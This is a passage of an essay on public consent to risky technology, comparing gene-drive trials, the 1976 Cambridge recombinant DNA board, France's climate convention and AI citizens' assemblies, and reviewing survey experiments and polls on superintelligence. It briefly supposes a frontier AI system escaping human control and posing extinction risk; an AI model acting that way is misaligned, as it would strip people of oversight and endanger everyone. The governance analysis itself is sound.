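Opponents can stretch the boundary too. Mila de Mier, an estate agent who led the protests, collected more than 168,000 signatures against the trial. Only about 75,000 people live in the Keys, so at least 93,000 of the signatures must have come from people elsewhere. It seems fair to give these people less say than the residents of Key Haven over a mosquito that dies out within months, but someone a thousand miles away might have a real stake in a gene drive.

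A second complaint is that the organisation that wants permission usually runs the process of getting it. Target Malaria chose how to inform the people of Bana, helped design their decision procedure and commissioned the audit of its own work. The three auditors were the consortium's global engagement manager, a colleague from its team in Mali and one outside expert. They nevertheless checked 49 criteria, found gaps in the team's analysis of local power and noted that people in Souroukoudingan understood less than people in Bana. The project asked Bana for its formal decision only after confirming that it had dealt with the important problems.

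Still, a team that has spent years preparing for a release is badly placed to notice when it has been too persuasive. Pare Toe and colleagues, several of whom worked on the project, admit that the audit was an internal tool and could not guarantee that the village's decision met ethical standards. They report that critics accused the project of using villagers as "guinea pigs", and opponents in Florida used the same words. An independent organiser would help, but Pare Toe and colleagues note that people who distrust the scientists and regulators may not trust a supposedly neutral third party either.

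People who live near a release site but outside the village have the least say. Target Malaria kept them informed and sometimes consulted them, but asked only the release village and the regulators to decide. This is reasonable for a release of 6,400 sterile males. But a successful gene drive released in Bana would spread beyond the village, and Burkina Faso's second city, Bobo-Dioulasso, is only about 20 kilometres away. The chief of Bana could hardly authorise a change to the mosquitoes in that city, let alone in Mali.

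### How far the comparison with AI goes

A gene drive is probably the closest thing in biology to a frontier AI system that might escape control. In both cases, a small group acting in one place could expose people elsewhere to a risk their countries had refused.

Releasing a gene drive and deploying a frontier AI system may also both be irreversible. Burkina Faso's government changed its mind within days of the 2025 release and could still act, because the insects were in one village, Souroukoudingan, and had no gene drive to spread them. If they had carried a working drive for a year, spraying the village would have been pointless. A government that regretted allowing an uncontrollable AI system might have less than a week to act.

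But these projects could start small. Esvelt's team can put mice on an uninhabited island, compare it with an untouched one and show residents the results before they vote. Target Malaria began with insects that could not breed. AI developers can also learn from testing weaker systems or limiting who uses a new one, and they may learn a good deal. But if a system might kill everyone, they cannot first try it in a place where it could kill only a few people. Nantucket's residents will be able to ask what happened to the hawks on the test island, but nobody could offer the public comparable evidence about extinction.

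The possible harms are also smaller in scale than those of frontier AI. Opponents in the Keys feared lasting damage to the local environment, and a doctor on Nantucket wanted proof that the mice would not hurt birds of prey. These worries are serious, but letting a majority of voters, or four representatives, decide for everyone else is easier to accept when the worst likely result is damage to local wildlife.

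The benefits are also more specific. Lyme disease has affected about 15 per cent of Nantucket's residents, so most voters there probably know someone who has had it. Burkina Faso reported about 7.3 million malaria cases and just under 2,000 deaths in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Most of the people who would live with the altered animals already live with the disease, and they can compare the two from experience.

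How urgently a particular cure is needed depends partly on how much progress is being made without it, even when the disease is terrible. Reported malaria deaths in Burkina Faso fell by 44 per cent between 2024 and 2025 without any gene drive. Such progress makes it more reasonable to wait for a safer drive, just as progress against ageing would weaken Bostrom's case for hurrying AI development.

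Before it trains a system, an AI company could still copy Esvelt's promise by naming a body whose refusal it would accept. The company would give up far more by making this promise than a university laboratory would, and the promise would not bind its competitors. It would also have to find a suitable body. Nantucket already had a Town Meeting whose decisions voters accepted, but no assembly has members from every place that a frontier AI system could endanger.

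## Lay panels with and without the power to refuse

In the summer of 1976, Harvard and MIT suspended some of their genetic experiments while a group of residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered whether the work was safe enough for their city. The city could have banned the experiments, so the residents' judgment could affect whether they went ahead. Most lay panels since then have had less influence, and no panel on AI seems to have been able to stop anything.

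### The Cambridge board

Recombinant DNA research joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, often inside bacteria. In the early 1970s some biologists began to worry that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines that graded laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. Some experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory.

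Harvard advertised a public meeting about its proposed P3 laboratory in a local newspaper's classified section, describing the project as a plan to "renovate" space and not mentioning recombinant DNA (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Few people came. Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the laboratory only after his secretary noticed a cover story about it in a weekly paper. He called public hearings, and the city council then voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed a P3 or P4 laboratory, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The universities complied, and the council later extended the moratorium.

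The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, but left the choice of members to the city manager. Sullivan (1976) explained in a letter to the council that he had decided against combining supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would try to sway the rest. He had also decided against a board of scientists, because few who knew the subject had not already taken a side. He named nine residents, including a nun on the staff of a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a nurse, two doctors and two former city councillors. They were not a random sample, and not all were neutral. Sheldon Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University, was close to Science for the People, a left-wing group that had campaigned against leaving the matter to scientists. (Later accounts mention eight members or seven. The first chairman, the city's health commissioner, seems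 to have dropped out.)

The board met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. Members wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. They agreed unanimously that it could go ahead in P3 laboratories, with more precautions than the NIH required. All P3 experiments would have to use weakened bacteria, for example, and the universities would have to check whether the bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers' intestines.

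Scientists on both sides respected the result. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praising the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, had only one reservation, that the board had been stricter than necessary.

On 7 February 1977 the council voted nine to none to pass an ordinance based on the board's recommendations. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned experiments that needed stronger containment than the board had approved, and created a city committee to oversee the rest. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

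### Whether the board had a veto

Formally, the board could only advise. Sullivan's letter told it to report its findings to the health commissioner, and the council made the decision. But the council could refuse to allow the research, because Massachusetts cities could prohibit anything they judged dangerous to public health. The council had also split five to four over a pause, so if the board had found the research unsafe, a ban or a much longer moratorium would have been likely. When Vellucci proposed a complete ban just before the final vote, his colleagues, who had the board's favourable report, rejected it.

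Board members seem to have treated refusal as a real possibility. They reported that the prospect of universities losing funds or researchers after a ban "was never an issue in the deliberations". But Sullivan had asked them a narrow question, whether the research might harm public health in Cambridge, and they considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside their remit. The Crimson quotes the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert recalling people who thought that moving genes between species violated God's law. Those people could attend the council's hearings, but the board would not rule on their objection.

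Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who guided the ordinance through the council, also doubted how much a refusal could achieve. She thought the research worthwhile, but according to Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, she said the city couldn't stop it, and that if scientists couldn't do it in their laboratories "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. A ban would still have mattered to Cambridge residents who feared a leak down the street.

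Some opposition remained after the approval. Vellucci voted for the ordinance after his ban failed, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. When the biotechnology company Biogen proposed a laboratory in East Cambridge in 1980, a former board member told the city that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". This was consistent with her earlier vote, because the board had assessed university research, not industrial production. By 1982, when Biogen applied to expand, nobody came to object. Scheffler links the change partly to the jobs and taxes the company promised, so the board's work does not fully explain it.

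Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped raise the alarm about recombinant DNA, predicted in March 1977 that people would judge future public reviews by the standard the board had set. Her speech appears in the U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

### A promise "without filter"

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate resembled the public much more closely than the Cambridge board did, but its members had less power over the people who would act on their advice. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in April 2019, after months of protests that had begun over fuel taxes. His government asked the 150 members, chosen by lottery, how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The members could reject particular measures,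 and they voted against a 28-hour working week, but nobody had asked them whether France should pursue the target.

Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020) recounts that Macron promised to submit the most fully developed proposals "without filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or to enact them directly by regulation. After seven working sessions, the convention's members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three of them (a tax on dividends, a 110 km/h motorway speed limit and a change to the constitution's preamble) and accepted the other 146.

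The members of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat thought "without filter" had a plain meaning, which the convention defined in a statement as neither reformulated nor adapted. The government used the phrase more loosely. According to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale, a junior minister, Brune Poirson, told deputies that the president had taken up the proposals in full, without filter, except for three of them. A deputy shouted that this was false before she could finish the sentence.

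By the government's count, 98 per cent of the proposals survived. *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, by the campaign group Réseau Action Climat, lists a dozen measures missing from the 2021 budget bill, where the group thought they belonged, although the government considered them partly or completely implemented. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had taken up only about 10 per cent of the proposals unaltered.

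The counts differ mostly because a weakened proposal can count as either a success or a failure. Members wanted to make ecocide (severe destruction of the environment) a crime, the gravest class of offence in French law. The government made it a lesser offence. According to Natura Sciences, members gave this response an average of 2.7 out of ten, while a source at the environment ministry said the disagreement had been open all along. Members also proposed banning advertising for the most polluting products in all media, according to Réseau Action Climat's *Tableau comparatif* (2021). The final law banned advertising for fossil fuels and, from 2028, for the most polluting cars.

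The members' statement acknowledged that the result would also depend on legislators, and several members gave evidence to the committee that examined the climate bill. They complained that the government had changed the proposals before legislators saw them, but they could not enforce the promise. In May 2021 a deputy submitted a citizen's question about it to the environment minister. The question, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (Forteza, 2021), was still unanswered when the deputy's term ended more than a year later, and it lapsed.

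### What AI assemblies have decided

The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence met by video for eight days in 2023. The university research team that organised it randomly selected 40 adults from 21 states, who heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists. Zhang (2024) reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that members discussed systems built on browsing histories, health records, pictures of faces or government records. "High risk" here meant dangers such as a wrong diagnosis or racial discrimination, not extinction. Most members wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is accountable when an AI system causes harm.

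Members could object to any of these uses, but no company or agency had agreed to act on their objections. Zhang, who led the project, reports no law or product that changed because of it. She presents the project as evidence that ordinary people can learn how AI works and discuss it respectfully across political differences, and she recommends that agencies hold more assemblies.

In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each to design public consultations, under a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. The company supplied sample questions, such as how a chatbot should describe public figures, and said the experiments were not meant to be binding for the time being. It later formed a small team to build on the results, and in 2025 it revised parts of its rules for model behaviour after surveying about 1,000 people. So public advice has had some effect on how OpenAI's models behave, but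 not on whether the company builds them.

Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026) describes a single day in March when 99 people from government, health care, finance, universities and civic groups, along with some members of the public, discussed AI at thirteen tables. The organisers called it a stakeholder assembly. It was not a citizens' assembly, which the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* defines as a group selected by random sampling.

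The university chose the themes, and its staff gave at least ten of the thirteen expert talks. According to the report, the recurring question was "not whether AI should be developed", but on whose terms and for whose benefit. Some people did want to refuse on one narrower matter, asking whether companies should have any access to Scottish patients' health data. The session reached no firm conclusion, but the recommendation calls for better "mechanisms and guidance for commercial access", with requirements for public benefit. The university wrote the recommendations and states that they are not a verbatim record of what participants produced. The recommendations also include long-term funding for the supercomputer the university hosts, and a standing citizens' assembly on AI with the university as partner. A standing assembly may well be a good idea, but the case for it would be stronger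 if it came from an organisation that did not expect to help run it.

Other AI assemblies have taken place, including one described in *The Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Rempel, Leeming and colleagues, 2025). None seems to have had the power to stop a developer from training or releasing a model. A technology company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions, as Meta did when it promised to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on whether individual posts stay up. But the board's members are mostly lawyers, journalists and other prominent people, not citizens drawn by lot, and they have no say over whether Meta builds an AI system.

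### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, gave the standard account of such differences in citizens' power in "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969). On the lowest two of her ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" citizens while pretending to involve them. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because citizens may hear and be heard but cannot make anyone follow their advice. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein classed arrangements that give citizens a veto as delegated power, the seventh rung.

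Arnstein argued that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", and that it lets those in charge claim to have considered all sides. She illustrated this with a French student poster that conjugated the verb "participate": I participate, you participate, he participates, we participate, you participate, they profit.

OpenAI's grants and the Edinburgh event belong on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder. The French convention fits her description of placation, in which citizens may advise at length but officials keep the right to judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible. The Cambridge board belongs on that rung too, judging by its written powers. Its members were also hand-picked, which Arnstein regarded as a typical trick of placation. Yet they had more effect on their city's laboratories than 150 French citizens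 had on the climate law, partly because the elected council was divided and willing to ban the work. The ladder, whose eight rungs Arnstein warned were a simplification, is useful for classifying a panel's written powers but can mislead about its influence.

Mona Sloane and colleagues made a similar complaint about AI in "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" (2020), which warned of "participation washing", a term modelled on greenwashing. A company would be doing this if it consulted people about how its chatbot should talk to users and then described its whole programme as democratic. The paper also pointed out that users do unpaid work for AI companies, for example by labelling pictures to prove they are human, and that this should not be confused with having a say.

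Whether the charge is fair depends on how someone uses the exercise. It would apply to a developer that held the same assembly as Zhang and cited it as permission, but not to Zhang's own assembly, which made no claim to have approved anything. Zhang also wants public research bodies to fund such projects to keep them independent of companies.

### Whether yes means anything if no would not

Critics are nearly right that a panel without the power to refuse cannot consent, since consent seems to require that a person could have refused. But suppose a surgeon has secretly decided to operate whatever his patient says. She doesn't know this, and she understands the operation and agrees to it. It is hard to deny that she consented, even though refusing would have changed nothing. The surgeon's attitude to her rights is terrible, but he did not have to override them because she agreed.

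Suppose a patient knows that her surgeon will operate regardless. She may still say yes, if only to make sure that he uses an anaesthetic. Her answer doesn't show that she wants the operation, and he could not honestly quote it as permission. Members of a lay panel are usually in this position because they know the limits of their powers. If they expect a company to release its model whatever they say, it is sensible to bargain for the safest version available. A vote of 120 to 30 for release with extra safeguards could come from 120 people who would have preferred no release. Ackermann's remark about Belmont shows how the same thing can happen to a legislature.

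A panel without a veto could partly avoid this by voting separately on whether the company should go ahead and on what conditions it should meet if it goes ahead anyway. The organisers would have to publish both results. The public would then have an honest record of what the members wanted, though the company could still proceed without their permission.

One good defense of advisory panels is that their advice can change decisions, as it did in Cambridge, where the council adopted nearly everything the board proposed. But the council was still undecided and had a moratorium in force. Advice is less likely to change the plans of a company that has already trained its model and told investors when to expect it.

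They can also point out that ignoring a published refusal is embarrassing and may be damaging. The mosquito commissioners in Florida respected Key Haven's non-binding vote, but they were elected, and AI executives are not. The damage also isn't always serious enough to be a deterrent. Macron's critics accused him for months of breaking his word to the climate convention, and he won re-election the following April, in a campaign that was mostly about other things. A company would have to weigh bad publicity against the revenue from a new model, and its rivals might not get any bad publicity.

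The most serious reply is that a panel should have a veto only if someone entitled to grant one has done so. The French government could fairly say that parliament makes the laws, even if that was a poor excuse for rewriting proposals it had promised to pass on. Cambridge dealt with this difficulty by having the board study the evidence and give its opinion, while the real power to refuse lay with an elected council that could be voted out.

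That seems to be enough for a panel's approval to support the legitimacy of a public decision, provided the body it advises can refuse and might do so on the panel's advice. The approval does not mean that people like Vellucci who still object have consented.

### What a veto over a frontier model would require

For frontier AI, the first difficulty is deciding when to ask the panel. In January 1977, Cambridge extended its moratorium by a final 30 days. This did not delay Harvard, which was still building a laboratory that would not be ready until May or June, but it did delay MIT, which already had some P3 laboratories ready. A refusal is easier to respect before anyone has spent much money, which is a reason to ask a panel before a company trains a model. At that stage, though, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. If the panel waits until just before public release, it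 can see test results, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and someone could have stolen it.

The panel would therefore need to decide at least twice, once before training and again before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses the model outside secure tests. Cambridge learned of Harvard's plans from dissenting scientists and a newspaper, so a law would have to require developers to tell the panel when a decision is due. Sullivan allowed his board to hire consultants and request reports from the universities' safety committees. An AI panel would need the right to demand a company's unpublished test results, because a company seeking approval has a reason to be selective about what it shows.

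A veto also needs legal force. The directors of OpenAI had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Zhang cites his return as proof that executives have the final say. A hundred strangers who met on a few weekends would have far less power over a company than its own directors, so their refusal would depend on a government willing to enforce it. An AI developer could ignore the $200 fine in the Cambridge ordinance, but not the power to close its premises.

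Massachusetts courts backed that kind of power. In the 1980s the consulting firm Arthur D. Little challenged a Cambridge ban on storing and testing certain toxic chemicals, which the firm was studying for the Defense Department. The state's highest court upheld the ban, ruling that federal legislation did not prevent stricter local health rules and that the city did not have to state its reasons. A legislature that wanted to give a panel's refusal legal force would therefore have an earlier example of a community forbidding dangerous research.

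Rival developers are a harder problem. Gilbert, fearing that the Cambridge rules would delay his work, did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. An accident there would probably not have harmed the people of Cambridge, but an extinction-level accident would threaten them wherever it happened. A veto over one company could even increase the danger if a more reckless competitor took its place. To prevent this, the veto would have to cover every developer able to build a comparable system, in every country where one operates. That would require something like the international agreements that some reformers have proposed.

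Strict rules do not always drive companies away. Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980, although the city's rules were tougher than those elsewhere, because it wanted to be near the universities and the political fight there was already over. The Genetics Institute gave up on neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules yet and whose frightened residents might have demanded a ban, and eventually moved to Cambridge too. But these companies were accepting regulation that let them work, so their choices don't show that a developer would accept a refusal.

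Finally, the law has to settle what happens if the panel reaches no decision. The Cambridge moratorium would end unless the council renewed it. In January 1977 Vellucci asked for another 90 days and lost, and the council compromised on 30. If the councillors had agreed on nothing, MIT could have resumed its experiments. A veto over frontier AI would have the opposite default, so a tied vote, a missing document or a postponed meeting would leave the model untrained or unreleased. The standard of proof would matter as much as this default. While experts disagree so widely, almost no frontier system could meet the board's demand for safety beyond all reasonable doubt, so legislators would have to choose between that standard and a numerical limit on risk.

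They would also have to maintain the law after passing it. By 1979 the committee overseeing recombinant DNA in Cambridge had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce the rules. The city had accidentally repealed those rules the year before, and the mistake was discovered only when Biogen wrote to ask about them.

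## Surveys and experiments on whether outsiders accept a panel's decision

Most people in Cambridge seem to have accepted the experimentation board's decision, but the evidence is mainly what councillors, scientists and protesters said at the time. Political scientists now study such reactions with survey experiments. They write several versions of a story about a political decision, varying the part played by a parliament, a referendum or a lay panel, and show each respondent one version at random. Respondents then rate how fair the process was and how willing they are to accept the result. Because the assignment is random, consistent differences in the ratings should come from the stories.

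No one seems to have run such an experiment on frontier AI, or on any other risk that could kill the respondents. The nearest subject is euthanasia. In a 2020 experiment by Henrik Christensen and colleagues, 1,552 people in Germany spent ten days in online discussions of either euthanasia or the sale of alcohol and then voted. The winners accepted the result more readily than the losers, although everyone had taken part. But a law on euthanasia concerns deaths that patients ask for, not a risk that some people impose on everyone.

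### Losing to a panel

*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) tested how people react when a decision goes against them. The researchers chose Ireland because its national panels on abortion and same-sex marriage had made such panels familiar. The 1,309 respondents considered a plan to pay every adult €200 a week in place of most welfare benefits, funded by higher taxes. Each respondent said whether they favoured the plan and was then given a story that ended with the opposite decision. The researchers did this because people who get what they want tend to think the process was fair however it worked.

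A third of the respondents read about a decision with no panel. Another third read that a panel had agreed with them but that parliament or the voters had overruled it. The rest read that a panel had recommended against their view and prevailed. The table shows how willing respondents were to accept the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10. Its figures are calculated from the published regression results.

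| Who made the final decision | No panel | Panel agreed with the respondent but lost | Panel disagreed with the respondent and won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Voters in a referendum | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

Averaged over both rows, a panel that won increased acceptance by about 0.6 points and the fairness rating by almost a point. A panel that lost increased the fairness rating by about half a point but had no clear effect on acceptance. A referendum had a larger effect than either, adding about 1.2 points to acceptance and 1.5 to fairness, which suggests that the losers minded less when the whole electorate had outvoted them.

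Only respondents who distrusted politicians were more willing to accept the decision when a panel had taken part. Many respondents also read the story carelessly. Afterwards, 22 per cent could not correctly say whether there had been a panel, and 34 per cent of those whose story included one could not recall its recommendation. The main results were similar among the roughly 40 per cent who remembered everything, but these were still quick judgements about an imaginary decision.

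A sponsor that rejects its panel's recommendations may end up with less support than if it had never convened the panel. Van Dijk and Lefevere's *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* reports an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. A panel increased political support when the government adopted its recommendations in full, but when the government rejected them, support fell below the level for a decision made without a panel. Germann and colleagues found no such backlash in Ireland. The Belgian experiment concerned transport policy, so the difference could come from the subject or the country. Both experiments involved governments, and people might react more strongly to a company that overruled a panel to release its own product.

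*Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* describes an experiment in which 2,146 Irish respondents won or lost up to three imaginary referendums. Each additional loss made them less willing to accept the decision, and three losses lowered their opinion of the political system as a whole. A person who opposed frontier AI could easily lose repeatedly if a panel considered every new model and approved most of them.

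### People like me

A later Irish experiment with 1,308 people used the same welfare plan and varied how well the panel matched the public. Parliament always followed the panel, and the result always went against the respondent. When the panel closely matched the public, ratings of fairness and acceptance rose by about 60 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The gain fell by about half if respondents read that the panel had five percentage points too many people from the other side, and it disappeared at 20 points.

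That should worry anyone organising a panel on AI. In the earlier example, people who accepted the risk were twice as likely to volunteer, which skewed the panel by 17 points. Organisers could lose most of the goodwill that a panel brings if they reported this skew, and might keep it if they said nothing. The value of a high rating therefore depends on what the raters knew about the panel.

Researchers in Northern Ireland studied how outsiders responded to a real panel. In 2019, 49 people met for a day in Belfast to discuss whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom, and on average they preferred to stay. The researchers then described the event to a sample of 1,018 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, these outsiders rated the panel members' similarity to themselves at 6.1 on average, compared with 2.5 for politicians. Their average willingness to accept the result was 5.8. Each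 additional point of similarity to the panel members was associated with about 0.6 points more acceptance, even after the researchers allowed for people's own views on the United Kingdom. The survey did not use random assignment, so people who already liked panels may have been readier to see the members as similar to themselves.

Choosing a panel by lottery may matter less to outsiders than advocates of the method expect. Jacobs and Kaufmann, in *The right kind of participation?*, found that people thought a decision more legitimate if it involved a panel chosen by lottery than if citizens had no part in it, but no more legitimate than if the citizens had volunteered. Pow, in *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public*, also found no overall effect of the selection method in Northern Ireland, although individuals differed. People may care whether ordinary citizens took part, and may object if they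 hear that the other side had too many seats, but pay little attention to how the members were chosen.

### Binding decisions and narrow majorities

Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, asked 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland what sort of panel they would prefer. After a video and arguments for and against various designs, each respondent saw five pairs of imaginary panels on climate change or refugees and chose one from each pair. The panels differed at random in nine features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

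Respondents were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a panel if its decision was binding than if it advised elected officials. They were 5.7 points more likely to choose one if politicians, civil servants and interested parties joined the discussion. They also preferred panels of about 500 people to panels of about 20, and a majority of about 71 per cent to one of about 52 per cent. Panels were equally popular whether their recommendation went to a referendum or to officials.

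This last result may not conflict with the large effect of referendums in Ireland, because Goldberg and colleagues asked people to choose a design, while Germann and colleagues asked how people felt after losing. Someone might see no need for a referendum beforehand and still find it easier to lose one than to lose a vote in parliament. Vittori (2024) found that Italians most wanted citizens to decide alone by referendum, though they also liked parliament to consult experts before deciding.

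A difference of 4.1 points is small, and since respondents had to choose one panel from each pair, it doesn't show that most people would refuse to obey a binding panel. Respondents generally thought panels were a fairly appropriate way to involve citizens, rating them 4.85 out of 7. The 264 who said they had served on a panel were more open to binding decisions, but even they did not clearly favour them. The experiment can't show whether those who had not served shared Lafont's worry about blind deference or were just wary of something new. Between 40 and 50 per cent of respondents in each country had never heard of such panels.

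Respondents also preferred panels whose conclusions they already agreed with. If a developer found strong public support for a panel after it approved a model, the developer would have to check whether people supported the panel itself or just its decision to approve the model.

### What Americans say about superintelligence

Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and reported their answers in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so the wording of the poll matters. The firm defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It told respondents that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks", which seems reasonably balanced.

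The 64 per cent who were against building superhuman AI under present conditions did not all want a permanent ban. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent of respondents said that nobody should ever develop it, and 34 per cent would allow it once it was confirmed to be controllable and safe. (The Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Another 16 per cent favoured development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), counts only those who said "as quickly as possible" as supporters of the status quo. Tegmark's 95 per cent therefore includes about 11 per cent who were content with normal business processes, which is arguably what the companies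 are following now.

Some answers were also hard to reconcile. Among respondents who worked in AI, the most popular approach was slow, heavily regulated development, yet 52 per cent of them supported unrestricted development. Polls can show majorities for opposite policies when some people agree with whatever the pollster proposes.

The poll is only loosely relevant to Bostrom's bargain. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to. They rated each reason separately, so nobody had to say how much risk of extinction they would accept in exchange for a much longer life. Häggström's guess that most people would find that question absurd remains untested.

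The same firm asked the newest question about building superintelligence at the end of September 2026, in a survey of 1,000 registered voters that defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 2025 question offered different answers to a different population, so the results don't show that opposition has fallen from 64 per cent.

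Polls by news organisations and universities give broadly similar results, but most of their questions are about AI in general. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarised its September results as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's July survey, *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", although more people expected it to improve the average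 person's life than to make it worse.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A YouGov poll in March 2025 found that 37 per cent were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. Concern has probably grown, but the exact change is unclear because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac published its poll in the same month as Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's warning.

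### Who Americans think should decide

When Bryson Gillette asked in 2025 who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth overall, but first among respondents who knew least about what AI can already do.

An earlier survey found a similar preference for international bodies. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI researchers, "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?" More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. About 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of researchers chose technology companies.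 The voters thought the risks more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and more of them wanted to slow or pause development. The researchers' answers may not be typical of their field, since only 120 of the roughly 8,000 invited took part.

Sponsors with different aims have also found support for outside control. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, found majority support for government regulation, testing by independent experts and cooperation between countries. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 and found that people were wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI.

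The four most popular answers in the 2025 poll did not include a decision by the public, whether by vote or by lottery. This may partly reflect the choices the pollsters offered, but it is a problem for advocates of lay panels. Many people who don't want the companies to decide seem to want scientists and officials to do it, and they might be just as unhappy if 150 strangers decided instead.

Critics of AI companies complain that no one sought the public's permission, but pollsters don't seem to have asked whether people feel that way. The nearest evidence concerns trust. The Future of Life Institute cites a Pew Research poll from April 2025 in which 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This doesn't show whether people want a say, because they could want one, or not care, whether or not they trust the companies.

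All these polls were conducted in the United States, but about 96 per cent of the people exposed to an extinction-level risk live elsewhere. The experiments are nearly as narrow because they come from wealthy democracies. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that support for replacing existing institutions with citizens' panels could be stronger in countries where those institutions have failed more often.

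### Accepting a decision and agreeing to a risk

The Irish welfare experiment shows particularly clearly why acceptance is not consent. Every respondent had just said that she wanted the opposite outcome, yet average willingness to accept the decision was 6.4 out of 10. Respondents were saying that they could tolerate a decision they had opposed, which is different from consenting to it.

People may accept a decision they opposed because they think the vote was fair, expect to win the next one or don't think protesting is worth their time. Governments need to know whether people will accept a decision because a welfare reform works only if most people pay their taxes and follow the rules. But an extinction-level risk doesn't depend on anybody's cooperation, and it falls equally on people who accept the decision and people who protest against it. A high acceptance score would mean that a developer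 could expect little resistance, but not that it had people's permission to impose the risk.

Consent also has to come before the decision, whereas researchers ask respondents, "How willing are you to accept the decision?" after telling them it has been made.

A favourable poll would not amount to permission either. Someone who tells a pollster that companies should build superintelligence is giving an opinion about policy, and she has no reason to think her answer will waive her rights, let alone anyone else's.

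Polls are better evidence that consent is missing. Thirty per cent of American adults, about 80 million people, say that nobody should ever build superhuman AI, and anyone who claims that everybody would agree to frontier AI has to explain why. The 2025 poll gives little support to the reply that these people would change their minds if they knew more. Among people who knew most about current AI, 79 per cent considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who knew least. The better-informed group was also older and more educated, so knowledge may not explain the difference, and people who have read about AI may not have heard both sides at length.

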